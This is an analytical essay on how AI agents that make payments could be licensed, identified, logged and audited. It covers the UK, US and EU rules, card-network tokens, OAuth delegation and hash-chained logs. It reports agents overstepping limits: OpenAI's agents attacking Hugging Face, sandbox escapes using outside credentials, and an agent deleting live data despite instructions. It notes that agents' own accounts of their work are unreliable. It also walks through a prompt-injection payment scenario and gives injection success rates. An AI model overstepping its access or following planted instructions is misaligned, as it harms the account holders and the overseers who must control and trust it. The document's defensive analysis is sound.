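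The exceptions help only a little. A bank can skip the check for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, or for payees the customer has already marked as trusted. EU rules also exempt online payments of up to €30, but the bank has to check again after five payments in a row or a total of €100, depending on which limit it applies, so an agent buying lunch for an office would reach the limit within a week.

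The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a user who gives an agent a standing budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised and therefore who must refund them under liability law. It suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, beginning with the user authorising the agent to act within set limits.

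Britain already has something close to a staged system, called the variable recurring payment. The customer authenticates once with her bank and sets a maximum for each payment, a maximum for each month and perhaps an end date. A licensed firm can then send payments without her, and the bank rejects any that exceed the limits. She normally has to fix the payee in advance, so this would work for an agent that pays the same electricity company a different amount every month, but not for one that chooses where to buy the ink.

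The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, says AI becomes more significant "when it moves from supporting action to taking action" (quoted in Freshfields, 2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review concluded that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. It also acknowledged that the UK has no definition of an agent's identity. Without one, a bank will struggle to verify an agent's authority. For now, the FCA's guidance to consumers describes several approaches, including approving each transaction and letting the agent work within limits set beforehand, Business Quarter reported. Approving each transaction fits the present rules much better.

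### The American rules follow the money

The United States has no federal equivalent of the payment initiation licence. It regulates money transmission, which broadly means accepting funds from one person and sending them to another person or place. A money transmitter must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, and nearly every state also requires its own licence. Running an unlicensed money transmission business is a federal crime.

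In America, an agent that holds a customer's balance and spends from it would probably make its supplier a money transmitter, and a supplier with customers across the country could need almost fifty licences. If the agent only instructs the customer's own bank, its supplier never receives the funds and probably needs none of these licences, though it would need FCA authorisation in Britain. The risk to the customer is much the same, since an agent with access to her current account can empty it even if its supplier never holds the money. The American test made sense when the main danger was that a firm would steal the money or go bankrupt while holding it, but it is a poor test for software that can make a mistake with money held elsewhere.

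### Banks shut the door

AI agents carry no licence that American banks could check, so the banks have been deciding for themselves which ones to admit. Axios reported in October 2026 that major US banks had detected unauthorised third-party agents inside customers' accounts, some of which seemed to be attempting things their users had not asked for, as quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). The banks blocked such agents because of concerns about unauthorised transactions, security and control over finances, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, so it's hard to tell how many accounts were involved or whether anyone lost money.

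In November, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest reportedly moved to block agents from accounts. British banks have less freedom to do this than American ones. Under the Payment Services Regulations, a bank must let an authorised provider reach an online payment account when the customer has consented. It can refuse only for justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the FCA. A British bank can therefore block an agent that signs in with a customer's password, but it can't exclude a licensed firm merely because the firm uses AI. This may be a supplier's best reason to apply for a licence, since it brings a right of access as well as duties. Warner's bill would offer American providers a similar combination of rights and duties with large platforms.

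The banks' security worries are reasonable, because a bank that sees a correct password and unusually fast clicking cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's. *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026) reports that the banks' trade body asked for clearer verification rules, citing questions about authorisation, delegation and liability. The FCA has told firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it may do and whether to accept its payments.

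Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping outsiders away. British banks were ahead of European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), which mentioned projects at NatWest and Lloyds. Someone has to check whether a bank's refusal is meant to prevent fraud or competition, and in Britain the reporting duty gives the FCA at least a chance to do so.

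### Muse arrives in Britain

Muse, a personal agent from Meta, may be the first big test of these rules. Meta launched it for American adults on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf. According to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026), Muse had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November, and Meta planned to bring it to the UK within weeks.

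Meta's Muse had arrived in the UK by 24 November, the day of the FCA's statement. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), a user who asks Muse to find a gift can close the app while it continues comparing options, but it has to return to the user at the checkout. Meta says that every purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Reading the user's inbox also requires its own permission.

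Asking the user to approve every payment is more cautious than letting the agent spend within a preset limit, and it avoids most problems with consent because a person is present when the money moves. But people get used to tapping "approve", and a user who has accepted forty sensible purchases may not look closely at the next one. Her approval also doesn't settle whether a supplier needs a licence, because that depends on the service the supplier provides.

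On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The UK's digital regulators had issued a joint statement on personal agents in October. The FCA will also discuss the rules with companies and policymakers in an "Agentic Policy Sprint", which had no date when the FCA announced it.

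### Card networks run a private licensing scheme

Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for shopping agents in April 2025. These come closer to a licence for agents than anything a government has enacted, since an agent needs the network's permission before it can use the scheme, and the network can take that permission away. The details differ between the two, but a purchase goes roughly like this:

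1. The agent's supplier registers with the network, which checks the supplier and gives the agent an identity that shops can recognise.
2. The customer adds her card, and her bank confirms that she is the cardholder.
3. The network issues a token, a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use. The customer might limit it to one pair of shoes, costing no more than £80, from one shop.
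4. The agent presents the token at the checkout. If the shop or the amount is wrong, the payment fails.

A stolen token of this kind is nearly worthless, whereas a thief with the card number could keep spending until somebody noticed. The network enforces the limit, so a prompt injection cannot raise it. But the network checks only the payment and has little information about whether the purchase was sensible, so an agent that bought the wrong shoes for £79 would pass every check.

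Unlike the FCA, the card networks see every card transaction and can cut off a misbehaving agent in seconds. But they earn fees when agents buy things, which gives them a reason to admit as many agents as possible. A supplier whose agent they reject also has no obvious equivalent of the appeal to the FTC in Warner's bill. And the networks have no power over payments made outside the card system. The wholesaler pays its suppliers by bank transfer, so no card network would see the £4,800 invoice.

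### One agent, three jobs

Suppose a British start-up sells households an agent that compares energy bills. The company then lets the agent pay the bills, and later has it find a loan for anyone who is short of money that month. The table shows what the start-up would need under UK law at each stage.

| What the agent does | Regulated activity | What the start-up needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public tariffs with a bill the customer uploads | None | Nothing |
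| Reads her bank account to see what she pays now | Account information | Registration with the FCA |
| Gives her the payment details, and she pays in her own banking app | None | Nothing |
| Sends the payment order to her bank | Payment initiation | Authorisation for payments |
| Holds a balance for her and pays bills from it | Issuing electronic money or executing payments | A payments or e-money authorisation with higher capital, and her money kept apart from its own |
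| Introduces her to a lender | Credit broking | A separate authorisation for consumer credit |

The start-up needs permission as soon as its agent looks inside the customer's bank account, even before it pays anything. It also needs authorisation to pay the bill if it sends the payment order, even when the customer approves the order on her phone, as happens with many payment initiation services. If it leaves her to make the payment herself, it doesn't need authorisation for that step. Alternatively, it could build on the service of a licensed firm, which would provide the regulated part and answer to the FCA for it.

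Credit is the step with the strictest rules. Introducing a customer to a lender is itself a regulated activity, so the start-up needs permission before the agent passes on her details, even if she never takes the loan. The lender also has a strong motive to check for that permission, even if no regulator asks it to, because it may be unable to enforce a loan that came through an unauthorised broker.

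If the customer were the furniture wholesaler, trading as a limited company, the rules on credit would mostly not apply, because UK consumer credit law protects individuals, including sole traders, and small partnerships. An agent could arrange a £50,000 loan for the company without the agent's supplier needing a credit licence, but the supplier would still need authorisation to initiate a £40 payment from the company's account.

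## How could anyone tell which agent acted, and on whose authority?

A regulator cannot suspend an agent, and a court cannot make its operator pay, unless someone can show which agent caused the harm and who put it to work. Ordinary logins often make this impossible to show. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's agent signs in to the bank with the bookkeeper's password and pays the £4,800 invoice. The bank's records show only that someone using her login paid it. If the money went to a fraudster, she can blame the agent and the wholesaler can blame her, and the records fit either explanation.

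### An agent with a borrowed password

A shared password also makes an agent hard to stop. The wholesaler can lock it out only by changing the password, which locks out the bookkeeper and any other agent that uses her login.

Many organisations seem to be in this position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to use tools, cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. The figure deserves some caution, because the survey came from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, which sells identity software and benefits if companies worry about this. Surapani and colleagues consider a request with a valid credential but no traceable human behind it more dangerous than one with no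 credential, because it passes every check.

In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many companies follow voluntarily, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Drawing on those responses, NIST warned that many of the weaknesses in agent systems were the same ones that had troubled identity management for decades. The project is still taking comments, so companies do not yet have a finished NIST standard for agent identity.

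Several kinds of credential already exist, and they differ in how much they tell the bank.

| What the agent presents | What the bank learns | What the bank still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's password | Someone knows her password | Whether she or an agent is using it |
| An API key, which is a long password for software | Some program has the wholesaler's key | Which agent is using it, for what task, or whether a thief copied it |
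| A delegation token | Which agent the wholesaler authorised, for what and until when | Whether a thief copied the token |
| A delegation token that works only with the agent's own secret key | The same, and that the sender also holds the secret key | Whether the agent has a good reason to make this payment |

### From request to revocation

Delegation tokens usually follow OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets people connect an app to their email or calendar without giving it their password. If the wholesaler's bank offered this kind of access, it would work roughly like this:

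1. **Request.** The agent's software asks the bank for permission to make payments and identifies itself as the wholesaler's invoice agent.
2. **Consent.** The bank sends the bookkeeper to its own login page, so the agent never sees her password. The page lists the permissions the agent has requested, and she accepts or refuses.
3. **Token.** The bank issues a token with a limited scope (what the agent may do) and an expiry time.
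4. **Action.** The agent sends the token with each payment order. The bank checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the payment.
5. **Revocation.** The wholesaler can cancel the token at any time, and the bookkeeper's own login keeps working.

For the £4,800 invoice, the token might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Token number | T-2291 |
| Account holder | The wholesaler |
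| Authorised by | The bookkeeper, at 09:00 on 1 December 2026 |
| Issued to | Invoice agent 7 |
| Scope | Pay approved suppliers from the main account |
| Limit | £500 per payment, with a person releasing anything larger |
| Expires | 17:00 the same day |

The invoice is over the limit, so the bank holds the payment until the bookkeeper releases it. If the agent sends a £300 payment to an account that isn't on the approved list, the bank refuses it, even if a prompt injection has led the agent to treat the account as the supplier's new one.

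Most tokens in use today are cruder than this. Surapani and colleagues cite a permission called "email.send", which lets software send email but doesn't limit the recipients or the purpose. A newer extension to OAuth can include details such as an amount and a payee. Nobody has found a standard way to turn an instruction like "pay the bills we owe" into a rule a bank's computer can check. The bank can enforce the £500 limit, but it cannot tell whether the wholesaler ordered the furniture.

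A revoked token may also keep working for a while. Some services check every token against a central list, so a cancellation takes effect almost at once. Others rely on the expiry time in the token itself, so a cancelled token can work until it expires. That is a good reason to issue tokens that last minutes or hours instead of months. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens for federal agencies and cloud providers. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

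A token can also outlast the reason for it. If the wholesaler cancels the furniture order at noon, the agent still has permission to pay the supplier until 17:00. The wholesaler could require fresh approval for each step, but Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start granting broad standing permission. They also recommend keeping the records of retired agents. An operator that deletes an agent's identity when revoking its access may be unable to explain later what the agent did.

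### When one agent hands work to another

In large jobs, a main agent often plans the work and gives parts of it to sub-agents, which may run on different models or belong to another company. Each handover can make it harder to tell who authorised what.

Surapani and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks a main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One email contains planted text requesting a payment. The main agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so it pays. The bank can identify the sub-agent but cannot tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

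Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Training a model to recognise planted text makes the failure less likely, but it is more dependable to ensure that a handover can only reduce an agent's authority. Some token designs use cryptography to let any holder add a restriction while preventing anyone from removing one. The main agent could add "read only, until 10:15" to its own token and give the restricted token to a sub-agent that reads the inbox. If that sub-agent then tried to pay someone, the bank would refuse.

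The problem in this example came from a finance sub-agent that had its own payment credential, so the operator would also have to remove that credential. The sub-agent could then pay only with a token derived from the user's request, and a request to summarise invoices would never produce such a token.

Each agent could also sign the token as it passes it on, giving the bank a list of everyone who handled the request. This works best inside a single organisation. When the work crosses from the wholesaler to a bookkeeping firm and then to the bank, each might check only the party just before it. If the wholesaler cancels the original token, the cancellation has to pass along the same route, and a sub-agent might already have a payment waiting. Tokens designed for chains of agents are mostly ideas and prototypes, and Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement around them as the shared intuition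 of a few early sources. A law requiring every operator to use them would be premature.

### Why agents are hard to count

The token in the example belongs to "invoice agent 7", but that name could refer to one running copy, all the copies or the model behind them. The operator might run ten copies at once, each handling one invoice and shutting down after forty seconds. The developer might update the model overnight, so that Tuesday's agent 7 behaves differently from Monday's. If one copy pays a fraudster, a regulator that wants to suspend "the agent" has to decide what to suspend. The copy that made the payment no longer exists. Suspending every copy would stop the wholesaler's payments, and suspending the model would cut off thousands of businesses that did nothing wrong.

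*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

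Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean linking an agent's action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity means telling one agent from another, where an agent is a lasting unit with consistent goals. A court needs only thin identity to make the wholesaler pay for a misdirected £4,800, because it doesn't matter which of the ten copies sent the money if all ten worked for the wholesaler.

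Thick identity matters if the law is to reward and punish agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues think the law should do this, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and holding the human liable won't prevent harm that the human could not control. A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if it interferes with that agent's goals, so anyone imposing one would have to know where one agent ends and another begins.

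### Companies run by agents

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. AI agents run it, but its owners must be identifiable humans.

Each A-corp has a unique digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to a managing agent, which can pass limited permissions to other agents. An action without the certificate doesn't count legally as the A-corp's action. An agent buying timber for its A-corp has to present the certificate, and the merchant has to check it, because otherwise there may be no contract to enforce. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they also propose a registry and legal mandates.

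The certificate solves the thin problem by linking each action to an owner. Incentives and bankruptcy are supposed to solve the thick problem over time. An A-corp owns the money and computing power its agents need, so the managing agents have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and go bankrupt. The survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals and take care to avoid damages, which would use up their resources.

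The first half of this argument is much more convincing than the second. A certificate works for contracts because both sides want the contract to be binding. The claim that A-corps would settle into stable agents is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and people could be badly harmed while the badly run ones went bankrupt. The prediction also requires agents to judge their incentives well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how a test was scored, and it's hard to see how the threat of a fine would have corrected that misunderstanding.

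A-corps could also make it harder for victims to get paid. Owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, a standard close to ordinary negligence. Otherwise, the victim could claim only against the A-corp, and its owners could leave very little money in it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) raise a similar concern that people could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. They also question whether accountability requires legal personhood, since existing law can already hold people and companies responsible. They report that Argentina's Congress has a bill from President Javier Milei to create entities of this kind, and that Delaware has a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

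*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent as a legal object rather than a legal person, and tying it to one or more identified people or companies, somewhat as a vehicle register ties a car to its keeper. The paper points out that today's technical systems can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave permission had the right to do so. The bank might know, for example, that the bookkeeper approved a token without knowing whether the wholesaler allowed her to approve tokens. Under the proposal, organisations would admit only registered agents. This scheme would do most of what an A-corp does to make operators pay, without creating another company that might be unable to pay.

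Neither kind of registry would help much against an agent that breaks in. OpenAI's agents had no reason to present a certificate to Hugging Face. Registration helps only when the agent needs the other side's cooperation, for example to open a bank account or rent computing power. Even then, an agent that can pass for a human may avoid the check.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A bill in the US Congress deals with these problems inside organisations. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would direct NIST to write standards and guidance that explain how an organisation can:

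- find every agent on its systems and keep a continuous inventory of them
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the vendor's word
- monitor agents as they work, looking for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside approved limits
- allow, refuse or revoke an agent's access at any time

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, and that NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards.

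The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, such as an American furniture wholesaler with no government contracts. Gottheimer's office says federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios describes the bill more loosely, as pushing contractors that bid for new work to meet the standards. Some private companies might follow the standards anyway, because suppliers that must meet them for government customers may find it easier to sell everyone the same product.

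The inventory is the most useful part of the bill. An employee can connect an agent to the company's email in a few minutes without telling anyone, and the company cannot revoke access it doesn't know about. Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents" and warn that heavy paperwork encourages people to hide them, so an organisation has to make registering an agent easier than leaving it unregistered. A good inventory would have caught a forgotten agent with access to a payment account. It would have helped less with the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI knew it was running the agents but not what they were doing.

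Several of the bill's supporters would benefit from it commercially. Palo Alto Networks sells network security. Infoblox, which sells software for managing internet addresses, praised the bill for promoting standards that build on the domain name system. They may well be right that these tools are needed, but NIST would have to make sure the standards didn't favour one type of product. Axios noted that other AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress.

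### What the log has to contain

Even a perfect token shows only what the agent was allowed to do. To find out what it did, an investigator needs a log. Surapani and colleagues list the kinds of information that such a log should contain, and for the £4,800 invoice the main entries might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent | The bookkeeper, acting for the wholesaler, at 09:00 |
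| Which agent acted | Invoice agent 7, with its copy number and model version |
| The token | T-2291, with its scope, limit and expiry |
| The instruction | "Pay this month's supplier invoices", and the email containing the invoice |
| The tool call | At 10:04, pay £4,800 to the account ending 3391 |
| The automatic check | Over £500, so hold for approval |
| The human approval | The bookkeeper released the payment at 10:07 |
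| The result | The bank paid at 10:08 |

If the agent had passed the work to a sub-agent, the log would also need to record each handover and the permissions granted with it. The approval entry should include what the bookkeeper saw. Her approval proves much less if her screen showed only "Approve payment?" than if it showed the amount, the payee and a warning that the supplier's bank details had changed that morning.

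The log should identify the token but leave out the secret part that makes it work. Otherwise a stolen log would be as dangerous as Moltbook's exposed database.

The bank, or separate software between the agent and the bank, should record payments. An agent's own account of its work is less reliable, as METR found when it reviewed transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

### How a log reveals tampering

Someone with access to a log may want to change it, and a hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a small change normally produces a different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so a change to one entry affects all the hashes after it.

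Real systems use hash functions too complicated to work out by hand, but a simplified one shows the idea. It starts with 1000. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in pounds and the last four digits of the payee's account number, and keeps the last four digits of the result as the new hash.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent requests a payment of £4,800 to account 3391 | 7 × 1000 + 4800 + 3391 = 15191 | 5191 |
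| 2. The bookkeeper approves £4,800 to account 3391 | 7 × 5191 + 4800 + 3391 = 44528 | 4528 |
| 3. The bank pays £4,800 to account 3391 | 7 × 4528 + 4800 + 3391 = 39887 | 9887 |

Suppose the invoice turns out to be fake, and the bookkeeper changes entry 2 to make it look as if she approved only £480. The hash for entry 2 becomes 0208, and the hash for entry 3 becomes 9647. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 9647 instead of 9887 and knows that someone has altered the log.

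If the bookkeeper controls the whole log, she can replace the old hashes with the new ones, and the chain will look consistent again. The wholesaler therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone she cannot influence, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor received 9887 at 11:00, the bookkeeper cannot change the earlier entries after that without causing a mismatch. She could still change them between 10:08 and 11:00, so it is better to send the hash more often.

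Someone could easily alter an entry without changing the toy function's hash, for example by adding £1 to the amount and subtracting 1 from the account number. Real hash functions use every character in the entry, including names and times, and cryptographers design them to make it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same hash.

A hash chain doesn't verify that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent writes that the bookkeeper approved a payment when she didn't, the chain will preserve the false entry. It also can't reveal actions missing from the log, such as a payment the agent made through an unmonitored second account.

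### Europe's logging rules have not started yet

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the operator, which the Act calls the deployer, for the logs it controls. An operator that runs a supplier's agent on its own computers may therefore have to store the logs itself.

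These duties were due to begin for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the postponement on 29 June 2026.

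Many agents will remain outside the rules even then. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The wholesaler's agent is probably not high-risk, although it can lose more money in an afternoon than many systems that are. Surapani and colleagues add that even a system with a listed use can avoid high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people.

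The Act also doesn't require a hash chain or a record of every handover between agents, so two companies could comply with logs of very different quality. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. It would have been enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found within two months. But people in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, and a supplier that discovers a missing payment while preparing its annual accounts could find that the agent's log has been deleted. Senator Warner's bill would require providers to keep real-time records, but it would let users have theirs deleted, which could remove evidence a third party needs.

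### Who gets to see the record

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute is also dangerous to keep. The wholesaler's log would contain its suppliers' bank details, its prices and probably some private emails. A personal agent's log could contain medical appointments and messages to a spouse. Surapani and colleagues describe complete logs as high-value targets for attackers. Data protection law in the UK and the EU also bars organisations from keeping more personal data than they need.

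Operators can reduce this conflict by storing the sensitive text separately, under encryption, and putting only its hash in the chain. If they later have to delete an email, the chain will stay intact, but nobody will be able to read what the agent read. They can also keep full records of payments and deletions but only brief ones of harmless searches. However, a search may look harmless until an investigator discovers that a page it returned contained a prompt injection.

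Outsiders raise a different problem. A shop that sells to an agent may want assurance that someone will answer for it, while the agent's owner may not want every shop to know who she is. Hadfield and colleagues propose a system that works somewhat like a number plate:

1. The owner registers the agent with a third party and proves who she is.
2. The registry gives the agent an identifier that doesn't reveal her name. In existing identity systems, a "pairwise" identifier of the kind they propose is different for each organisation, so two shops cannot compare records to follow her purchases.
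3. A shop can ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for more information, such as what the agent has permission to do. A sale of printer ink might need no check at all, while a bank could require full details before a large transfer.
4. A neutral third party holds the most sensitive data in escrow. It discloses the data only through a proper legal process, after the agent has caused harm.

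The system also has to handle copied agents, so Hadfield and colleagues want it to track which agents came from which. They also want it to work for any agent, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They say industry could begin without new laws by adopting existing standards or ones that others have proposed.

Escrow is a better compromise than a public register, which would let anyone look up whose agent had visited a clinic's website. But the escrow holder would attract attackers, because a single breach could link millions of people to their agents. A legal process can also take weeks, and a victim whose account an agent is emptying needs help within minutes. In urgent cases, the registry could suspend the agent's identifier immediately and reveal the owner's name only after a court had approved it. Suspension would need safeguards too, or a company could disable a competitor's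 agents with false complaints.

A more basic weakness of the voluntary version is that careful operators will register but fraudsters won't. The identifiers will therefore protect people only if banks, shops and cloud companies start refusing agents that lack one. A shop that would lose sales by refusing them has little reason to go first. Access to payments seems the most promising place to make registration compulsory, because banks already have to check who their customers are and a thief usually needs to move the money somewhere.

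### What a log cannot explain

Even if the wholesaler has done everything well, its log gives only the order of events, and an investigator still has to infer the cause. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened an email containing a line that asked it to use a new bank account, then sent a payment to that account. The planted line is the obvious explanation, but the agent might have copied the wrong account number from an old invoice from the same fraudster.

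Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Operators should keep that text when they can get it, because it may help an investigator decide where to look. But a court shouldn't treat it as proof of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a sensible explanation that doesn't match the process behind its output.

Signatures don't solve this either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone's key signed an instruction and proving that the person intended what followed. In the gym case, a signed record could have proved that Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, but not that he wanted it to remove another customer. Direct evidence of that would have required asking him before the agent did it.

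An investigator can sometimes test a theory by running the agent again. She could give the same model the same emails on a copy of the accounting system, with and without the planted line, and count how often it pays the fraudster. If it pays in 40 runs out of 100 with the line and never without it, the line probably caused the payment. This test requires a log complete enough to recreate the situation. It also requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn long before the dispute reaches court.

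## What would a mandatory audit check, and how far could it be trusted?

A law could require the furniture wholesaler to let an outside auditor examine its invoice agent before the agent starts work, once a year, or after something has gone wrong. Each occasion calls for a different audit, and an operator could pass one and fail another.

| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Who does it | What counts as failure |
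|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's controls | Permissions, approval records and attempts to exceed the limits | An outside auditor with access to the operator's systems and the bank's settings | The agent can do something its task doesn't require, or a limit doesn't hold |
| The agent's behaviour | Thousands of trial runs on copies of real systems | A testing laboratory, usually with the supplier's help | The agent does something forbidden more often than the standard allows |
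| An incident | Logs from the operator, the bank and the developer | A regulator, or an investigator it appoints | Nobody can reconstruct what happened, or the operator reported it late or left the cause in place |

### Testing the operator's controls

DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes between an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. An auditor of controls mostly compares access with intended authority. The wholesaler intends its agent to pay approved suppliers up to £500 at a time, but the agent's access includes anything the bank lets its credential do. The auditor should get the list of permissions from the bank, because the wholesaler's own list may omit one that somebody added and forgot.

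She should then try to break the limits, for example by sending a payment of £501 or one to an account that isn't on the approved list. She could also cancel a token and time how long it keeps working. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for their agents and to make each action attributable to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The auditor can test the shutdown by using it in the middle of a working day. She should also check for unfinished work, because an agent stopped after paying a bill but before marking it as settled may pay it again when it restarts.

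Human approvals are harder to audit. The records may show that the bookkeeper approved 400 payments last month, but not whether she read any of them. If she took two seconds over each, she probably didn't read them. With the owner's permission, the auditor could also slip a false invoice into the queue and see whether she catches it.

An audit shouldn't count written instructions to the agent as a control. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI*, cites a technology company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem. The company had told it not to guess or run destructive or irreversible commands.

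### What ordinary audits found in a credit business

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how a financial firm's usual audits applied to AI agents that the three had deployed for a consumer credit product. The agents carried out "know your customer" checks, which establish who an applicant is. They settled about four in five cases the same day, whereas staff had previously taken several days.

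The first problem was that the agents had permissions nobody could justify. Reviewers found this in an access review, a check that each account has only the permissions its holder's job requires. The firm had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ran by default on software accounts that could do far more than any of them needed. The review process was designed for human employees with job descriptions. Nobody had exploited the extra access, but it was still an adverse audit finding.

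Internal audit also found that the firm had logged the agents' tool calls but couldn't match the logs to applicants' cases. This is a serious fault under American law, because a lender that refuses someone credit must state the main reasons accurately. One agent retrieved documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results, so a record of each model's output didn't show which document had led to a refusal. Guda and colleagues had to treat the messages between the agents as the main evidence instead.

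The auditors also found an outdated policy in the agents' document store. Because of it, the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. A test of behaviour could easily have missed this, since the agents were correctly following the document they had.

Internal audit or observation of the live system, rather than simulated attacks, revealed two of the three failures that Guda and colleagues report as negative results. This is a good argument for routine audits of permissions and records, but it rests on a single deployment described by people who worked on it, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere. The paper also proves mathematically that its proposed check passes a case exactly when the case's records satisfy five rules that Guda and colleagues chose, but the proof cannot establish that a real firm's records are true.

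In April 2026, American bank supervisors revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, but Guda and colleagues report that it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". An auditor checking a bank's AI agent therefore gets little specific help and has to work from general rules on risk, security and credit decisions.

### Measuring how an agent behaves

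To audit behaviour, testers give an agent realistic jobs on a copy of the operator's systems and count how often it does something forbidden. Developers already publish some results of this kind. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

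An auditor could learn from the gap between 39% and 3%, which is too large to dismiss. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means almost nothing unless Anthropic ran tens of thousands of scenarios. Anthropic made the sandbox easy to escape, so the figures don't predict that an invoice agent will misuse a credential 3% of the time. They show that the behaviour persists in the newest models when the barriers are weak, which makes it more important to check the barriers.

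Prompt injection test results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reported a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 63%. These figures are a year old, and newer models may well resist better. But anyone can email the wholesaler a hundred invoices, so a standard based on single attempts would make its agent look much safer than it is.

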